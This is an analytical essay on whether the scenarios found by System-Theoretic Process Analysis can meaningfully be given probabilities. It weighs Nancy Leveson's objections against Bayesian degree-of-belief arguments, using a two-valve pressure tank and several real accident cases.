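# Should the findings of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) be given probabilities?

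## What STPA finds, and what a probability could be attached to

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, which is the study of how a system could cause harm and how to prevent it. The analyst draws the system as a set of control loops, in which a person or computer sends commands to a process and gets information back, and then works out how that control could become unsafe. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed STPA and wrote its handbook with her colleague John Thomas. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) says that engineers in aviation, defence and the car industry use it widely.

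STPA produces a set of written scenarios with no probabilities, though people who learn the method often want some. In the workshop slides *Discussion of Some FAQ Submitted by Workshop Attendees*, Leveson takes up the question "What if I need risk number?" and answers that one cannot simply add numbers to STPA scenarios. Other engineers add numbers to the scenarios anyway.

The older methods assume that accidents come from component failures. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe the usual procedure, which is to divide the system into components, work out the probability that each will fail, and combine the results into a figure for the whole. This works as long as the components operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and do not affect one another through feedback. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that these conditions held, or held closely enough, for the electromechanical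 systems that engineers used to build.

According to Leveson, software changed the situation because a program does not wear out. It does what its developers intended, and when it contributes to an accident, it is usually because what they intended was unsafe in the circumstances. Her main example is a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Staff were restarting a reactor after maintenance when an unforeseen chemical reaction began to produce gas. Liquid in a separation vessel rose above its limit, and an automatic protection system closed the line to the flare to keep the liquid out, which also trapped the gas. Although the safety devices were working as designed, the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded.

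STPA is based on Leveson's theory of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). STAMP treats safety as keeping a system's behaviour within limits. Broken parts are one of many ways to lose that control.

### The four steps, applied to a tank

Leveson's slides contain a small worked example: a pressurised tank with two relief valves, the second a backup for the first.

STPA begins by identifying losses and hazards. A loss is anything stakeholders find unacceptable, such as death or injury in an explosion. A hazard is a system state that, together with bad conditions in the environment, leads to a loss. For the tank, the hazard is overpressure. Leveson and Thomas insist that a hazard describe the whole system, so "valve 1 sticks" is a possible cause rather than a hazard. An analyst who lists causes this early may well overlook the less obvious ones.

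The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. The tank has two controllers, a human operator and a computer. The operator reads the pressure and two indicator lights, one for each valve. The operator can open and close valve 2 directly, but has to go through the computer to open valve 1. The computer passes the command on and reports the position of valve 1 to the operator. Each controller also has a process model, its internal picture of the state of the process. The operator's is a mental model, while the computer's may be just a variable with the value "open" or "closed". An arrow in the diagram means only that a channel exists. A command may still get lost, or the person or machine receiving it may not follow it.

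The third step is to find the unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

- the controller does not give it when the situation needs it;
- the controller gives it when it does harm;
- the controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- the controller stops it too soon or keeps it up too long.

Every entry has to state the context, because whether opening a relief valve is safe depends on the pressure. Leveson's list for the operator includes not sending an open command to either valve when the pressure is too high, opening valve 2 too late, and closing valve 2 in the mistaken belief that the pressure has come down. The software may send the open command to valve 1 too late and still report the valve as open. Reversing each entry gives a requirement, for example that the software must send the open command within a set number of seconds.

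In this step, the analyst never asks how often any of it will happen. Leveson and Thomas call STPA a worst-case method. They keep an unsafe control action on the list even if the design includes a safeguard against it, because the safeguard may not work when needed.

The last step produces loss scenarios, which describe what could cause an unsafe control action or cause a safe one to be badly executed. The analyst examines the controller, the feedback it receives, the path its commands take and the process it controls. In Leveson's slides, the operator might not send the command to open valve 1 because another emergency keeps them from reading the pressure in time, because the layout of the control panel leads them to misread it, or because the pressure monitor is badly calibrated and shows the wrong value.

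In another of her scenarios, the operator does everything right. The pressure rises, and the operator tells the computer to open valve 1. The computer sends the command, but valve 1 sticks or the command never reaches it. The software updates its process model when it sends the command, without checking whether the valve opened, so it reports to the operator that valve 1 has opened. The operator therefore leaves valve 2 shut, and the tank explodes.

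Something very similar happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. The light on the control panel showed whether the valve had power, not whether it was open, and Thomas (2014) notes that nobody had told the operators this. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, lists the lack of a true position indicator among the root causes and says a "command to close" signal is not an adequate substitute.

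### What a fault tree of the tank contains

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to combinations of causes through AND and OR gates. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur, while the event above an OR gate occurs if at least one event below it does. A presentation from the University of Nottingham lists some typical events at the bottom of a tree, each a failure of equipment or a person: a pump fails to start, a valve fails closed, a flow sensor fails to indicate high flow, or an operator fails to respond.

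Pressure tanks have been a stock example in this literature since the *Fault Tree Handbook*, according to *OHA of a Pressure Tank*. *Causal analysis of a pressure tank* includes a tree for a design much like Leveson's, except that the computer opens valve 1 by itself when a sensor detects high pressure. The explosion requires excess pressure while both valves are shut. Valve 1 stays shut if it fails or if the computer does not open it. The computer may not open it because the pressure monitor has failed, the computer's output comes too late, or the computer issues no command. Valve 2 stays shut if it fails, if the operator is inattentive, or if the operator does not know to open it. Under that last event, the tree lists two failures, a position indicator and an indicator light that fail in the "on" state.

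The fault tree partly covers two of the scenarios that Leveson presents as missing from it. Its boxes for an inattentive operator and a failed pressure monitor include the events in those scenarios, though not the reasons behind them. The tree does not cover the false report. It allows for an indicator that wrongly shows "open", but only because the indicator has broken. In Leveson's scenario the indicator works, and it shows what the software's designers arranged for it to show.

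A sensor that detects the valve's real position would therefore help, whereas a more reliable indicator would not. The false report also links the two valves, which the tree puts on separate branches as though their problems were independent. When valve 1 sticks after a command, the operator receives a message that makes valve 2 seem unnecessary, so the backup is lost in exactly the case the designers added it for.

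An experienced analyst could add a box for the false report, since no rule about gates forbids it. Jahanian (2025) observes in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* that the soundness of the results often depends on the user's expertise. Critics dispute whether fault tree analysis leads an ordinary user to think of such a box. In his MIT thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas says that traditional techniques such as fault trees overlook flawed requirements and other important causes, and he offers STPA as the remedy.

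How much more STPA finds in practice is less settled than its handbook suggests. Leveson and Thomas write there that in all the comparisons they know of, STPA found every scenario that the older methods found and many more. Leveson's 2026 article is more careful, at least about HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a method common in the chemical industry in which a team looks for deviations from intended operation. She writes that there are very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP and that those published often use very simple systems and inexperienced STPA teams.

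The comparison she rates highest, which Jamal and colleagues published in 2022, concerned a carbon dioxide removal unit at a fertiliser plant. One expert team applied HAZOP and another applied STPA, and neither knew of the incident that later occurred there. The HAZOP team produced 436 actions but did not notice that nobody had written a requirement to shut off a gas supply valve, an omission that contributed to a hydrogen fire. The STPA team was less than half the size, took less than half the time, and anticipated the causes of the incident. The comparison covers only one plant, and this account of it comes from STPA's inventor, but the test was blind and checked the findings against a real event.

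### Five kinds of content

Whether a probability makes sense for a loss scenario depends on what the scenario contains. The contents fall into five kinds. Leveson's tank has examples of the first four. For the fifth, suppose the plant's owner replaces the pressure monitor with a camera and a neural network that reads a dial.

| Kind | Example from the tank | What decides whether it occurs |
|---|---|---|
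| Random hardware failure | Valve 1 sticks through wear | Physical processes that differ from one valve to the next |
| Design flaw | The software records valve 1 as open once it has sent the command | The design, plus whatever triggers the flaw |
| Human behaviour | The operator misreads the pressure | What the operator sees, knows and has to do at that moment |
| Environmental condition | An emergency elsewhere in the plant draws the operator away | Events outside the system's boundary |
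| Error of a learned component | The network misreads the dial in strong glare | The image, and what the network learned from its training data |

A random failure is a breakdown whose timing varies among components of the same design. Of a thousand identical valves, some will stick this year and others in a decade. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but an engineer can count the failures and describe their pattern with a rate.

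A design flaw is present in every copy of the system and acts whenever its triggering conditions occur. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, is an example. Its software was meant to shut down the descent engines when sensors on the legs detected touchdown. Those sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers expected the signal, but according to Leveson and Thomas, the software requirements did not mention it, and the computer shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024) stresses in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* that the vibration from the unfolding legs was within its design limits and that the computer did what its specification required. A second lander with the same software would have fallen in the same way if it had received the same signal.

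An STPA analyst looks for the reasons behind an operator's behaviour, which a box labelled "operator inattentive" treats as random. *STAMP-Based Analysis of SBS Tank 731 Overflow Accident*, by Leveson, Stringfellow and Thomas, examines a refinery acid tank that overflowed and released sulphur dioxide. The operator acknowledged a high-level alarm, disabled it and did nothing further. The conditions in the control room explain this better than carelessness does. A broken flow meter showed no flow into the tank, and one of the two level transmitters had been erratic for a year and a half. The operator had closed the control valve but could not confirm that it had really closed, and was busy with another unit. The operator concluded that the liquid was barely touching the sensor and that the alarm was false. Another operator with the same instruments and workload might well have concluded the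 same.

STPA considers environmental conditions from the start because its definition of a hazard refers to them, but they rarely cause a loss alone. In one of Leveson and Thomas's examples, an aircraft's automatic brakes do not come on after landing because the brake computer has not registered the touchdown. The wheels may be hydroplaning on a wet runway (an environmental condition), a filter in the design may be delaying the wheel-speed signal, or a speed sensor may have broken. One scenario can thus include several kinds of cause, and a single probability for the scenario would have to combine them. The false report at the tank also combines a random failure (the stuck valve), a design flaw (the report) and a human response that was reasonable given the information available.

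A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Leveson and Thomas's general list of reasons for unsafe controller behaviour has no separate entry for a learned component's errors, so an analyst would have to file them under a flawed control algorithm or a flawed process model. These errors resemble design flaws in that every copy of the component has the same weaknesses. But nobody specified those weaknesses, and developers can run the component on thousands of test images and count its mistakes, much as they would count stuck valves.

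### Risk, and two readings of probability

Engineers who put numbers on risk usually describe a risk by a scenario, its likelihood and its severity. STPA supplies the scenario. It also gives some information about severity, because the analyst links each scenario to a hazard and each hazard to possible losses, which the stakeholders can rank. It does not supply the likelihood. Leveson does not consider this a gap, because risk in STAMP depends on how well the controls enforce the limits on the system's behaviour, and its definition does not include the probability of failures.

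A probability can be a frequency or a degree of belief. A frequency is the long-run share of trials or operating hours in which an event occurs. If valves of a certain type stick in 3 of every 10,000 commands over the long run, the frequency is 3 in 10,000. A degree of belief is how confident someone is in a claim, given their evidence. An engineer who has not yet read the tank's software might be 20 per cent confident that it reports commands as positions. That figure is not a frequency, because the program does this either in every copy or in none. Reading the code would move the engineer's confidence close to 0 or 100 per cent without changing anything about the tank.

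The distinction is easy to miss with a design flaw, because a design flaw also involves a frequency. The false report does no harm until valve 1 fails to open on command. How often that happens depends on the valve and on the operating profile, the mix of situations the system meets in use. An analyst can therefore ask both how confident an engineer is that the flaw exists and how often its trigger will occur if it does. The two figures follow the same arithmetic, so the analyst could multiply them without noticing that one expresses confidence and the other a frequency.

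People who give STPA's findings numbers put them into fault trees, Bayesian networks or risk matrices. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables connected by arrows, without loops. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given its parents, which are the variables with arrows leading into it. A risk matrix is a grid that rates a risk by category of severity and category of likelihood.

Whether STPA's findings should be given probabilities involves two questions. The first is whether they can have probabilities, which requires an event that recurs, or a claim someone could be more or less sure of, for the number to describe. The second is whether anyone should use the number, given where it came from and what decision depends on it. A person could accept that the engineer's 20 per cent means something and still refuse to approve a tank based on it.

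## The case against giving these findings probabilities

Leveson answers the question "What if I need risk number?" on one slide from 2024. She asks why the engineer needs the number and whether a bad number is worse than none. She then objects that traditional methods leave out design errors, software and other causes "for which there are no probabilities". Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) breaks accidents into events, gives each a probability and combines them into an overall figure. Leveson says that nobody has ever shown that PRA works, and that it almost surely does not. She adds that people are terrible at estimating risk. In her view, engineers who have to rank findings should use something other than likelihood, perhaps how far designers could control or mitigate each one.

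These objections support three different claims. The first is that no such probability exists, so a figure for "the requirement is missing" describes nothing and no amount of data will help. The second is that the probability exists but nobody can estimate it with useful accuracy, a problem that more data or a better method might solve. The third is that an estimate does harm once people have it, because of what they then do or stop doing. In that case, an organisation could keep the estimates and change its rules for using them.

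Leveson and Thomas often combine a claim about what the errors are with a claim about what anyone can estimate, sometimes in one sentence. For example, Leveson (2015) writes in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* that many of the errors behind accidents are not stochastic, and that a probability therefore cannot estimate their likelihood.

### Software and people as random events

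The first chapter of the STPA handbook gives the clearest basis for the claim that no probability exists. Older methods treat an accident as a chain of events and combine the events' probabilities. Leveson and Thomas point out that this requires the events to be stochastic. They call something stochastic if a probability distribution or statistical pattern can describe its average behaviour or expected range, even though nobody can predict it precisely. They say that software and humans are not stochastic in this sense. An analyst therefore has no probability to enter for either.

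MIT OpenCourseWare's *Traditional Hazard Analysis*, a set of 2016 course slides, many of them by Thomas, gives reasons for the step about software and humans. Software behaves the same way every time, so it is not random. People adapt, and adaptation is not random either. People also differ from one another, so their actions, unlike coin tosses, are not independent and identically distributed. For example, an operator who has sat through ten false alarms will probably treat the eleventh differently from the first.

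The point about software holds for the program itself, but the situations the program meets vary. In Leveson's tank example, the software gives its false report only when valve 1 sticks. If the valve sticks in 3 of every 10,000 commands, the false report occurs at the same rate, and nobody can predict which commands it will follow. The false reports therefore fit the handbook's definition of stochastic.

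The argument does rule out a failure rate that belongs to the program alone. A type of valve wears out at much the same rate wherever conditions are similar, so an engineer can look the rate up. But the same program might give hundreds of false reports in a plant with bad valves and none in a plant with good ones. The presence of the flaw can't have a frequency either, because all copies of the program are alike. Defenders of probabilities answer that a degree of belief doesn't need repeated trials.

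The point about people is weaker. Events still have probabilities even if those probabilities change from one event to the next. They lack a single stable rate that an analyst could get by pooling records. An average of missed alarms at twenty refineries might fit no particular operator, and might be out of date a year after a new alarm system came in. This makes the probabilities hard to estimate.

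Leveson and Thomas (2023), in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, see no way to evaluate how likely operators are to make an error when supervising computers. Operators used to read gauges and push buttons, and engineers assumed they could measure how reliably people did so. Supervising computers is much harder mental work.

### Combining the parts

Even if every event had a sound probability, an analyst would still have to combine the probabilities. Analysts usually multiply them at an AND gate, which is correct only if the events are independent. At an OR gate they usually add them, which is exact only if the events never happen together, though it is close enough when the events are all rare.

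Suppose that each valve on Leveson's tank fails to open in 3 of every 10,000 emergencies. If the failures are independent, both valves fail in 9 of every 100 million emergencies. But if the operator always believes the false report, both valves stay shut in at least 3 of every 10,000, more than 3,000 times as often.

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) argues that hidden links between failures are common in accidents. One of her examples is a risk assessment for an offshore oil platform that treats failures of the foundation, the deck and the jacket (the steel frame that holds the deck up) as mutually exclusive ways for an accident to start. But a builder short of money might use inferior materials in all three, and then a single wave could break them together. The assessment's chain of events leaves out the shortage of money. Leveson borrows the name "Titanic coincidence" for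 an accident that looks like extraordinary bad luck only because someone multiplied the probabilities of events that had a common source.

Software also adds links. The handbook takes an example from Gregg Bartley and Barbara Lingberg of the US Federal Aviation Administration, about aircraft in which different manufacturers supply functions that share data. One function broadcasts a signal called "flaps extended". The signal could mean that the flaps have reached their first position, that they have left the "up" position, or that the pilot's lever has moved. The flaps leave "up" almost at once but may take 5 to 10 seconds to reach the first position, and after a hydraulic failure the lever may move while the flaps do not.

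Suppose the flap engineers change the signal so that it reports the position of the lever instead of the flaps. The interface document stays the same, so nobody has a formal reason to tell the engineers whose functions use the signal. Those functions now receive different information under the old name. A calculation that treats these functions as independent of the flap software would be wrong, even though no part has broken and every part meets its specification.

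This objection is about estimating the probability of an accident, and doesn't show that the accident has none. Leveson writes that assuming independence in the case of the *Titanic* leads to "a large underestimate of the true risk", which presupposes that there is a true value. The objection is strongest for links that nobody has noticed, because an analyst who knows of a link can allow for it in the calculation. MIT OpenCourseWare lists as a limitation of fault trees that common-cause failures, in which several supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason, are not always obvious. An engineer who wants numbers could take that as a good reason to do STPA first, since STPA finds the link between the tank's two valves.

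### What the figures leave out

A PRA includes only the events that its analysts thought of and could put a number on. Leveson says in her 2011 book that design errors usually enter the calculation only indirectly, through the failure rates of parts. She also says that analysts do not know how to get probabilities for management decisions and safety culture, so they often leave them out and otherwise make up a number.

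Her example closely resembles the tank. An Air Force system had a relief valve and a backup, and its designers had wired the indicator to show that the valve had power, not that it had opened. The system exploded after an operator trusted the indicator. Analysts had done an extensive PRA and correctly judged that the two valves were unlikely to fail together, but they had not considered the wiring. Leveson says the probability of the wiring error "was not quantifiable", and that anyone who noticed the error should have fixed it rather than given it a probability.

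That advice is sound when the problem can be fixed by using a different wire. It is less useful for a finding such as "the operator is busy with another emergency", which no redesign can remove altogether, or when an analysis produces several hundred findings and the budget covers only some of them. The engineer then has to choose which findings to address, and some idea of how often each one matters would help.

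The demand for numbers can also change what analysts look for. In the early 1990s, Leveson and her students helped certify TCAS, a system that warns pilots of other aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. The project's fault tree included detailed human and software behaviour because its makers valued completeness over quantification and did not limit the boxes to what they could quantify. In the handbook, Leveson calls it the most complete fault tree she had seen in 35 years, though she adds that STPA would have found more. If she is right, at least part of what she dislikes in fault trees comes from the wish to calculate with them rather than from their logic gates.

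*Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, a 2019 article by Leveson, gives a case where the omissions changed the rating. The official assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable. The assessors relied on duplicate hardware and rigorous software development. Duplicate hardware protects against wear but not against a design error in both copies, and rigorous development does not supply a missing requirement. The assessors also considered failures one at a time and often assumed that the crew would respond correctly. Leveson's group applied STPA to the same helicopter and found what she calls realistic and relatively likely scenarios for every failure the assessment had dismissed as improbable.

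This is the judgement of STPA's inventor on a rival analysis, and "relatively likely" is itself an estimate of likelihood. But the direction of the error does not depend on her judgement. Leaving out some of the ways an accident can happen cannot raise its estimated probability, so a total that covers only hardware failures is a minimum for the whole, provided its figures are sound. It is a mistake to call that total the risk of the system, but calling it the contribution of hardware failures would be accurate and possibly useful.

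### Rates from the past

Most failure rates come from records of earlier equipment. Leveson observes in the 2019 article that people usually build a new system because the existing ones are no longer good enough, so the new system differs from those in the records. Even when the design stays the same, its use and surroundings change. She believes that systems tend to become riskier over time, as operators take shortcuts and managers under pressure relax the safeguards.

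A risk estimate can depend on assumptions that are not stated with it, such as those recorded in the TCAS documents. The designers required the system to cope with up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. They assumed that traffic might reach that density by 1990 and would not exceed it for the next 20 years. They also assumed that commercial aircraft would fly no faster than 600 knots, that every aircraft would carry a working transponder, and that the other aircraft would not make an abrupt manoeuvre that defeated the escape. An engineer could have calculated the collision risk correctly from these assumptions in 1990, and the estimate could still have become wrong later because of drones.

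Old records also reflect the design flaws and management habits of the organisations that produced them. A failure rate for oil platform decks depends on how well past builders designed decks and how closely governments inspected them. In her 2011 book, Leveson recommends that every PRA describe the conditions behind its figures so that a reader can judge whether they still apply, rather than concluding that such rates are worthless.

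She goes further in the 2015 article, writing that estimating a probability is not very controversial if future design and use will closely resemble the past and there are enough data. The argument from drift is therefore a warning about new and changing systems and isn't specific to STPA's findings. How often a valve sticks will also drift if the plant cuts its maintenance budget, but few engineers would conclude that valves have no failure rate.

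### Biased judgement and the wrong goal

Where there are no records, someone has to estimate the probabilities by judgement. Leveson reviews the psychological research on how people make such judgements, much of which goes back to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People give more weight to evidence that supports what they already think. They judge an event more likely if examples come easily to mind, which favours whatever has been in the news. If something has never happened, they try to imagine how it could, and if they can't, they decide that it is nearly impossible. They judge slow, cumulative causes less likely than dramatic ones. They often stop looking once they have found one possible cause, and if that cause is unconvincing, they underestimate the danger.

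Some of these errors come from thinking of too few ways for the event to happen, and STPA requires the analyst to think of more. Leveson accepts that understanding the causal scenarios leads to better decisions about vulnerability "and even likelihood". She also says that the biases affect estimates of risk whether or not they use probabilities. A team that ranks its findings as serious or minor by discussion is subject to the same biases as a team that writes down percentages.

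Leveson's direct evidence against PRA is weaker than the slide suggests. In the 2015 article she cites studies in which different groups assessed the same system and got very different frequencies. That is a serious result, because at most one of the groups can have been close to the truth. She also says that very little scientific data validates PRA, and that validating it would take a long time because it predicts future events. This supports the claim that "nobody has ever shown that it works", but not the claim that it "almost surely does not".

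The claim that numbers do harm rests partly on how people read them. In the handbook, Leveson says that people assume numbers are well founded and seldom challenge them unless they are wildly wrong. As a result, she says, independent reviewers tend to examine an assessment more deeply if it has no numbers. She bases this on experience and cites no experiment.

The rest of the claim is that engineers often estimate likelihood too early. In preliminary hazard analysis, a common procedure, they list the hazards at the start of a project and estimate how likely each one is before anyone has worked out how it could come about. They may then drop the hazards they rate as unlikely. Leveson says she has helped investigate many accidents caused by hazards that engineers had dismissed this way. The handbook calls dismissing hazards this way a very common cause of accidents and advises against using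 either PRA or informal estimates of likelihood to justify ignoring a hazard.

Her experience investigating accidents deserves weight as evidence that engineers sometimes dismiss hazards wrongly and that people die as a result. It cannot establish how often a low estimate is mistaken, because the hazards that engineers were right to dismiss cause no accidents and so are never investigated. Knowing that such mistakes happen may still be enough to justify a rule against dropping hazards early, since listing a hazard takes little effort.

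Leveson also thinks that people who calculate a system's risk often have the wrong goal. An attendee's blog post, *All we can do is find problems*, quotes the last slide of her talk at an MIT workshop. Hazard analysis by any method can help find problems but cannot prove that none exist, and an analyst who uses it to prove a system safe is "using it wrong". The aim should be exploration, not confirmation. The 2016 course slides similarly recommend trying to prove the system unsafe. An analyst who needs the total risk to come out below a target has a reason to stop looking for problems once it does.

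This is a strong objection to using a number to show that a system is safe enough, but it hardly applies to using one to show that a system is too dangerous. If an incomplete analysis with reasonable figures already gives an unacceptable total, the missing scenarios can only raise it, so the engineers have found a problem.

### Vulnerability in place of likelihood

Engineers who reject likelihood still have to decide what to watch, because they cannot check everything. The handbook addresses this in its chapter on leading indicators, which are warning signs that an assumption behind the safe design has become weak or false. For TCAS, one could be denser traffic than the designers expected. Leveson tells readers that they are "free to assign probability or likelihood" to the indicators, but says her group has had better results with levels of risk based on engineering, management, psychological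 and sociological knowledge. Her reason is that nobody can accurately predict the probability of future events.

The contrast between vulnerability and likelihood comes from Leveson's 2015 article, an earlier and more technical treatment of the same subject. An assumption is vulnerable if it could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. The analyst classes failure only as possible or impossible, without estimating its probability, and any assumption that could fail is a candidate for the monitoring programme. Leveson says it is impossible "in a world of imperfect engineering and changing human behavior" to assess the exact probability that software will issue an unsafe command, or that operators will make a mistake or change their behaviour.

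Listing an assumption does not commit designers to an expensive safeguard. They may prevent the assumption from failing, for example with an interlock that enforces the order of two steps. They may prepare for its failure, for example with an automatic shutdown. They may also name a future event, such as a change in air traffic rules, after which someone must check the assumption again. But they may not drop the hazard at the start and forget it until the first accident.

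Leveson's distinction between possible and impossible depends partly on likelihood. She acknowledges that a meteorite could hit an aircraft, but says this is so implausible that engineers can treat it as impossible. In practice, then, "impossible" includes events that are too unlikely to bother with, and she doesn't state a value for that threshold. She grants that one could reasonably say she is using plausibility as a proxy for likelihood, but answers that choosing between two categories leaves less room for error than estimating a figure such as 3.5 in 10 million or choosing among vague words such as "remote" and "improbable".

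Leveson has a point, since people whose probability estimates differ by more than a factor of a thousand may still agree that an operator could misread a dial. But the method gains this reliability by leaving out how likely each event is, so a misread dial and a once-in-a-century flood both count as possible. Leveson ranks findings by severity, which is usually enough to decide how much effort a hazard deserves, according to the 2016 course slides. But severity can't rank findings that lead to the same loss, as all the scenarios for the tank do.

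Planning for everything possible also costs more than planning for what is likely. Leveson admits this but argues that the cost is bearable, partly because STPA is, in her experience, cheaper than the older methods. When her group analysed safety management in NASA's Space Shuttle programme, it listed 250 risks. The programme was already collecting 600 measurements a month, and most of the risks needed no continual checking because controls or contingency plans could deal with them. In another project, Ioannis Dokas and colleagues used an extension of STPA at a drinking water plant and identified 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the plant. The approach is workable, but managers and staff still had to judge which signs were important enough to add to their safety system, and they chose 14.

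### Where Leveson accepts likelihood

Leveson's 2019 article is the most accommodating of her texts, because it aims to improve the risk matrix rather than abolish it. She writes that for critical hardware failures they have identified, analysts can calculate how much redundancy and similar measures affect likelihood. Valve 1 sticking through wear would be one such failure. For other causes, she proposes judging likelihood by the strength of the available controls, which doesn't require failure rates.

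She also speaks freely in that article of making unsafe control actions (UCAs) less likely. In one of her examples, helicopter pilots do not press the pedals far enough to counter the twisting force of the main rotor. The instruments may have failed, they may work but show too little, or the crew may be confused about the automation's mode. Only the first of these causes involves a broken part. Leveson says that each cause can lead to requirements and design features that reduce its likelihood "and thus the likelihood of the UCA and the hazard". She adds that more complete scenarios give better estimates of likelihood.

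This is hard to reconcile with the slide's claim that design errors and software have no probabilities at all. If a better display makes a pilot's mistake less likely, the mistake had some likelihood before. Most of her texts fit the reading that such likelihoods exist and can rise and fall, but that nobody can put a trustworthy figure on them for software and people. An engineer can be sure that a position sensor on valve 1 would make an explosion at the tank less likely without knowing whether the reduction would be by a factor of two or two hundred.

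## The case for probabilities as degrees of belief

Leveson and Thomas look for failure probabilities in recurring events and find none for software. Bayesians treat every probability as a degree of belief, so they can assign a failure probability to a single program as well as to a thousand valves. George Apostolakis, an MIT engineer who has advised US nuclear regulators, wrote in 1990 that "probability is a measure of belief". The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) quotes his reasoning that people can sense that one event is more likely than another, and that a probability expresses this as a number.

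The Stanford risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, uses a die to illustrate two kinds of uncertainty. If the die is fair, each face has a probability of 1 in 6, and only the result of the next throw is unknown. This is aleatory uncertainty, or randomness in the world. If the die may be loaded, the probabilities themselves are unknown. This is epistemic uncertainty, or a gap in knowledge. Statistics generally deals only with randomness, while Bayesian probability also covers gaps in knowledge.

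Researchers at City University in London, among them Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and Peter Bishop, applied this distinction to software. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall arguing some thirty years earlier with software experts who held that programs fail systematically, and that reliability figures for them are therefore meaningless. The researchers answer that "systematic" means only that a program that has failed in certain circumstances will fail again whenever exactly those circumstances return. Nobody knows beforehand which circumstances those are or when they will arise.

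John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, also attributes the randomness to the circumstances, not to the bug. So Bayesians accept most of what Leveson and Thomas say about programs, but reject the conclusion that an analyst has no probability to assign.

### Presence and trigger

A possible flaw involves two unknowns: whether it is there, and whether the next demand will trigger it. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act, such as an emergency in which a reactor must shut down. If the program can fail only through this flaw, then

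P(failure on a demand) = P(flaw present) × P(trigger on a demand, given the flaw)

This follows from a rule that Paté-Cornell considers essential to all calculations about scenarios. The probability that two events both happen is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first, whether or not the events are independent.

Bayesians consider it legitimate to multiply the two factors in the formula, although one is a degree of belief and the other is a frequency, because a known frequency determines how confident someone should be about a single case. If an engineer knows that a trigger occurs on 1 demand in 10,000, and knows nothing special about the next demand, the engineer should be 0.01 per cent confident that the trigger will occur on that demand. Both factors are then degrees of belief, and so is their product.

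Suppose an engineer has a degree of belief of 0.1 that a shutdown program contains a certain flaw, which would cause a failure on 1 demand in 10,000. The engineer's probability of a failure on the next demand is 0.1 × 0.0001, or 1 in 100,000. But the program's actual failure rate is either zero or 1 in 10,000, depending on whether it contains the flaw.

This matters over many demands. The table compares the program with equipment that fails at random on 1 demand in 100,000, with each failure independent of the others.

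| | Program that may have the flaw | Equipment with independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure on the next demand | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected failures in 100,000 demands | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | about 0.10 | about 0.63 |
| Expected failures, if there are any | about 10 | about 1.6 |

The equipment's chance of avoiding failure is 0.99999 to the power of 100,000, or about 0.37. The program is certain not to fail if the flaw is absent and almost certain to fail if it is present, so its chance of at least one failure is very close to 0.1.

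Now suppose that two identical channels run the program, and that either can shut the reactor down. Either both copies have the flaw or neither does, and both receive the same inputs, so the probability that both fail on a demand is 1 in 100,000. It would be 1 in 10 billion if their failures were independent. *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems* (2011), a report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a common, though possibly cautious, assumption that a software failure that disables one channel disables every redundant channel running identical software.

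An engineer can use 1 in 100,000 to compare this flaw with another on a single demand, or to estimate the average number of failures when deciding how much to spend on a repair. The engineer should not multiply it across channels or use it to calculate the chance that the system never fails in its lifetime. Bishop and colleagues warn against the lifetime calculation. The errors can go in opposite directions. In this example, treating the demands as independent overstates the chance of any failure about sixfold, while treating the channels as independent understates the chance of a joint failure by a factor of 100,000. To avoid both errors, the analyst must keep the two factors separate until the end of the calculation.

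Keeping them apart also lets the engineer learn from experience. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives the belief in the flaw after n demands without a failure:

P(flaw present, given n successes) = 0.1 × 0.9999ⁿ ÷ (0.1 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.9)

After 10,000 successes the belief falls from 0.1 to about 0.04, and after 50,000 it is below 0.001. A single failure raises it to 1, which makes failure on the next demand ten times as probable as it was at the start.

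A systems theorist can accept this arithmetic and still object to the inputs. The 0.1 exists only because nobody has checked for the flaw, and checking a program for one known flaw usually costs far less than an accident. The trigger frequency depends on the rest of the system, which another team may change without telling anyone, as in the "flaps extended" example.

An adversary may also search for the conditions that trigger a failure. In the mailing-list discussion *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, one contributor objects that the software failures that occur in combat are rarely stochastic in any realistic sense, because the conditions behind them are irregular, interdependent and competitive. A Bayesian can still hold a degree of belief about what an enemy will do, but cannot get it by counting how often the trigger occurred in peacetime.

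### After STPA has found the flaw

Once an analyst has found the false report in the tank's software, the probability that the flaw is present is 1. If the team does the analysis before anyone writes the software, the scenario describes a possible flaw, and its probability stays below 1 until someone can inspect the finished software. Even when the flaw is certain, the team does not know how often the trigger will occur, whether the repair will work, or which other flaws it has missed.

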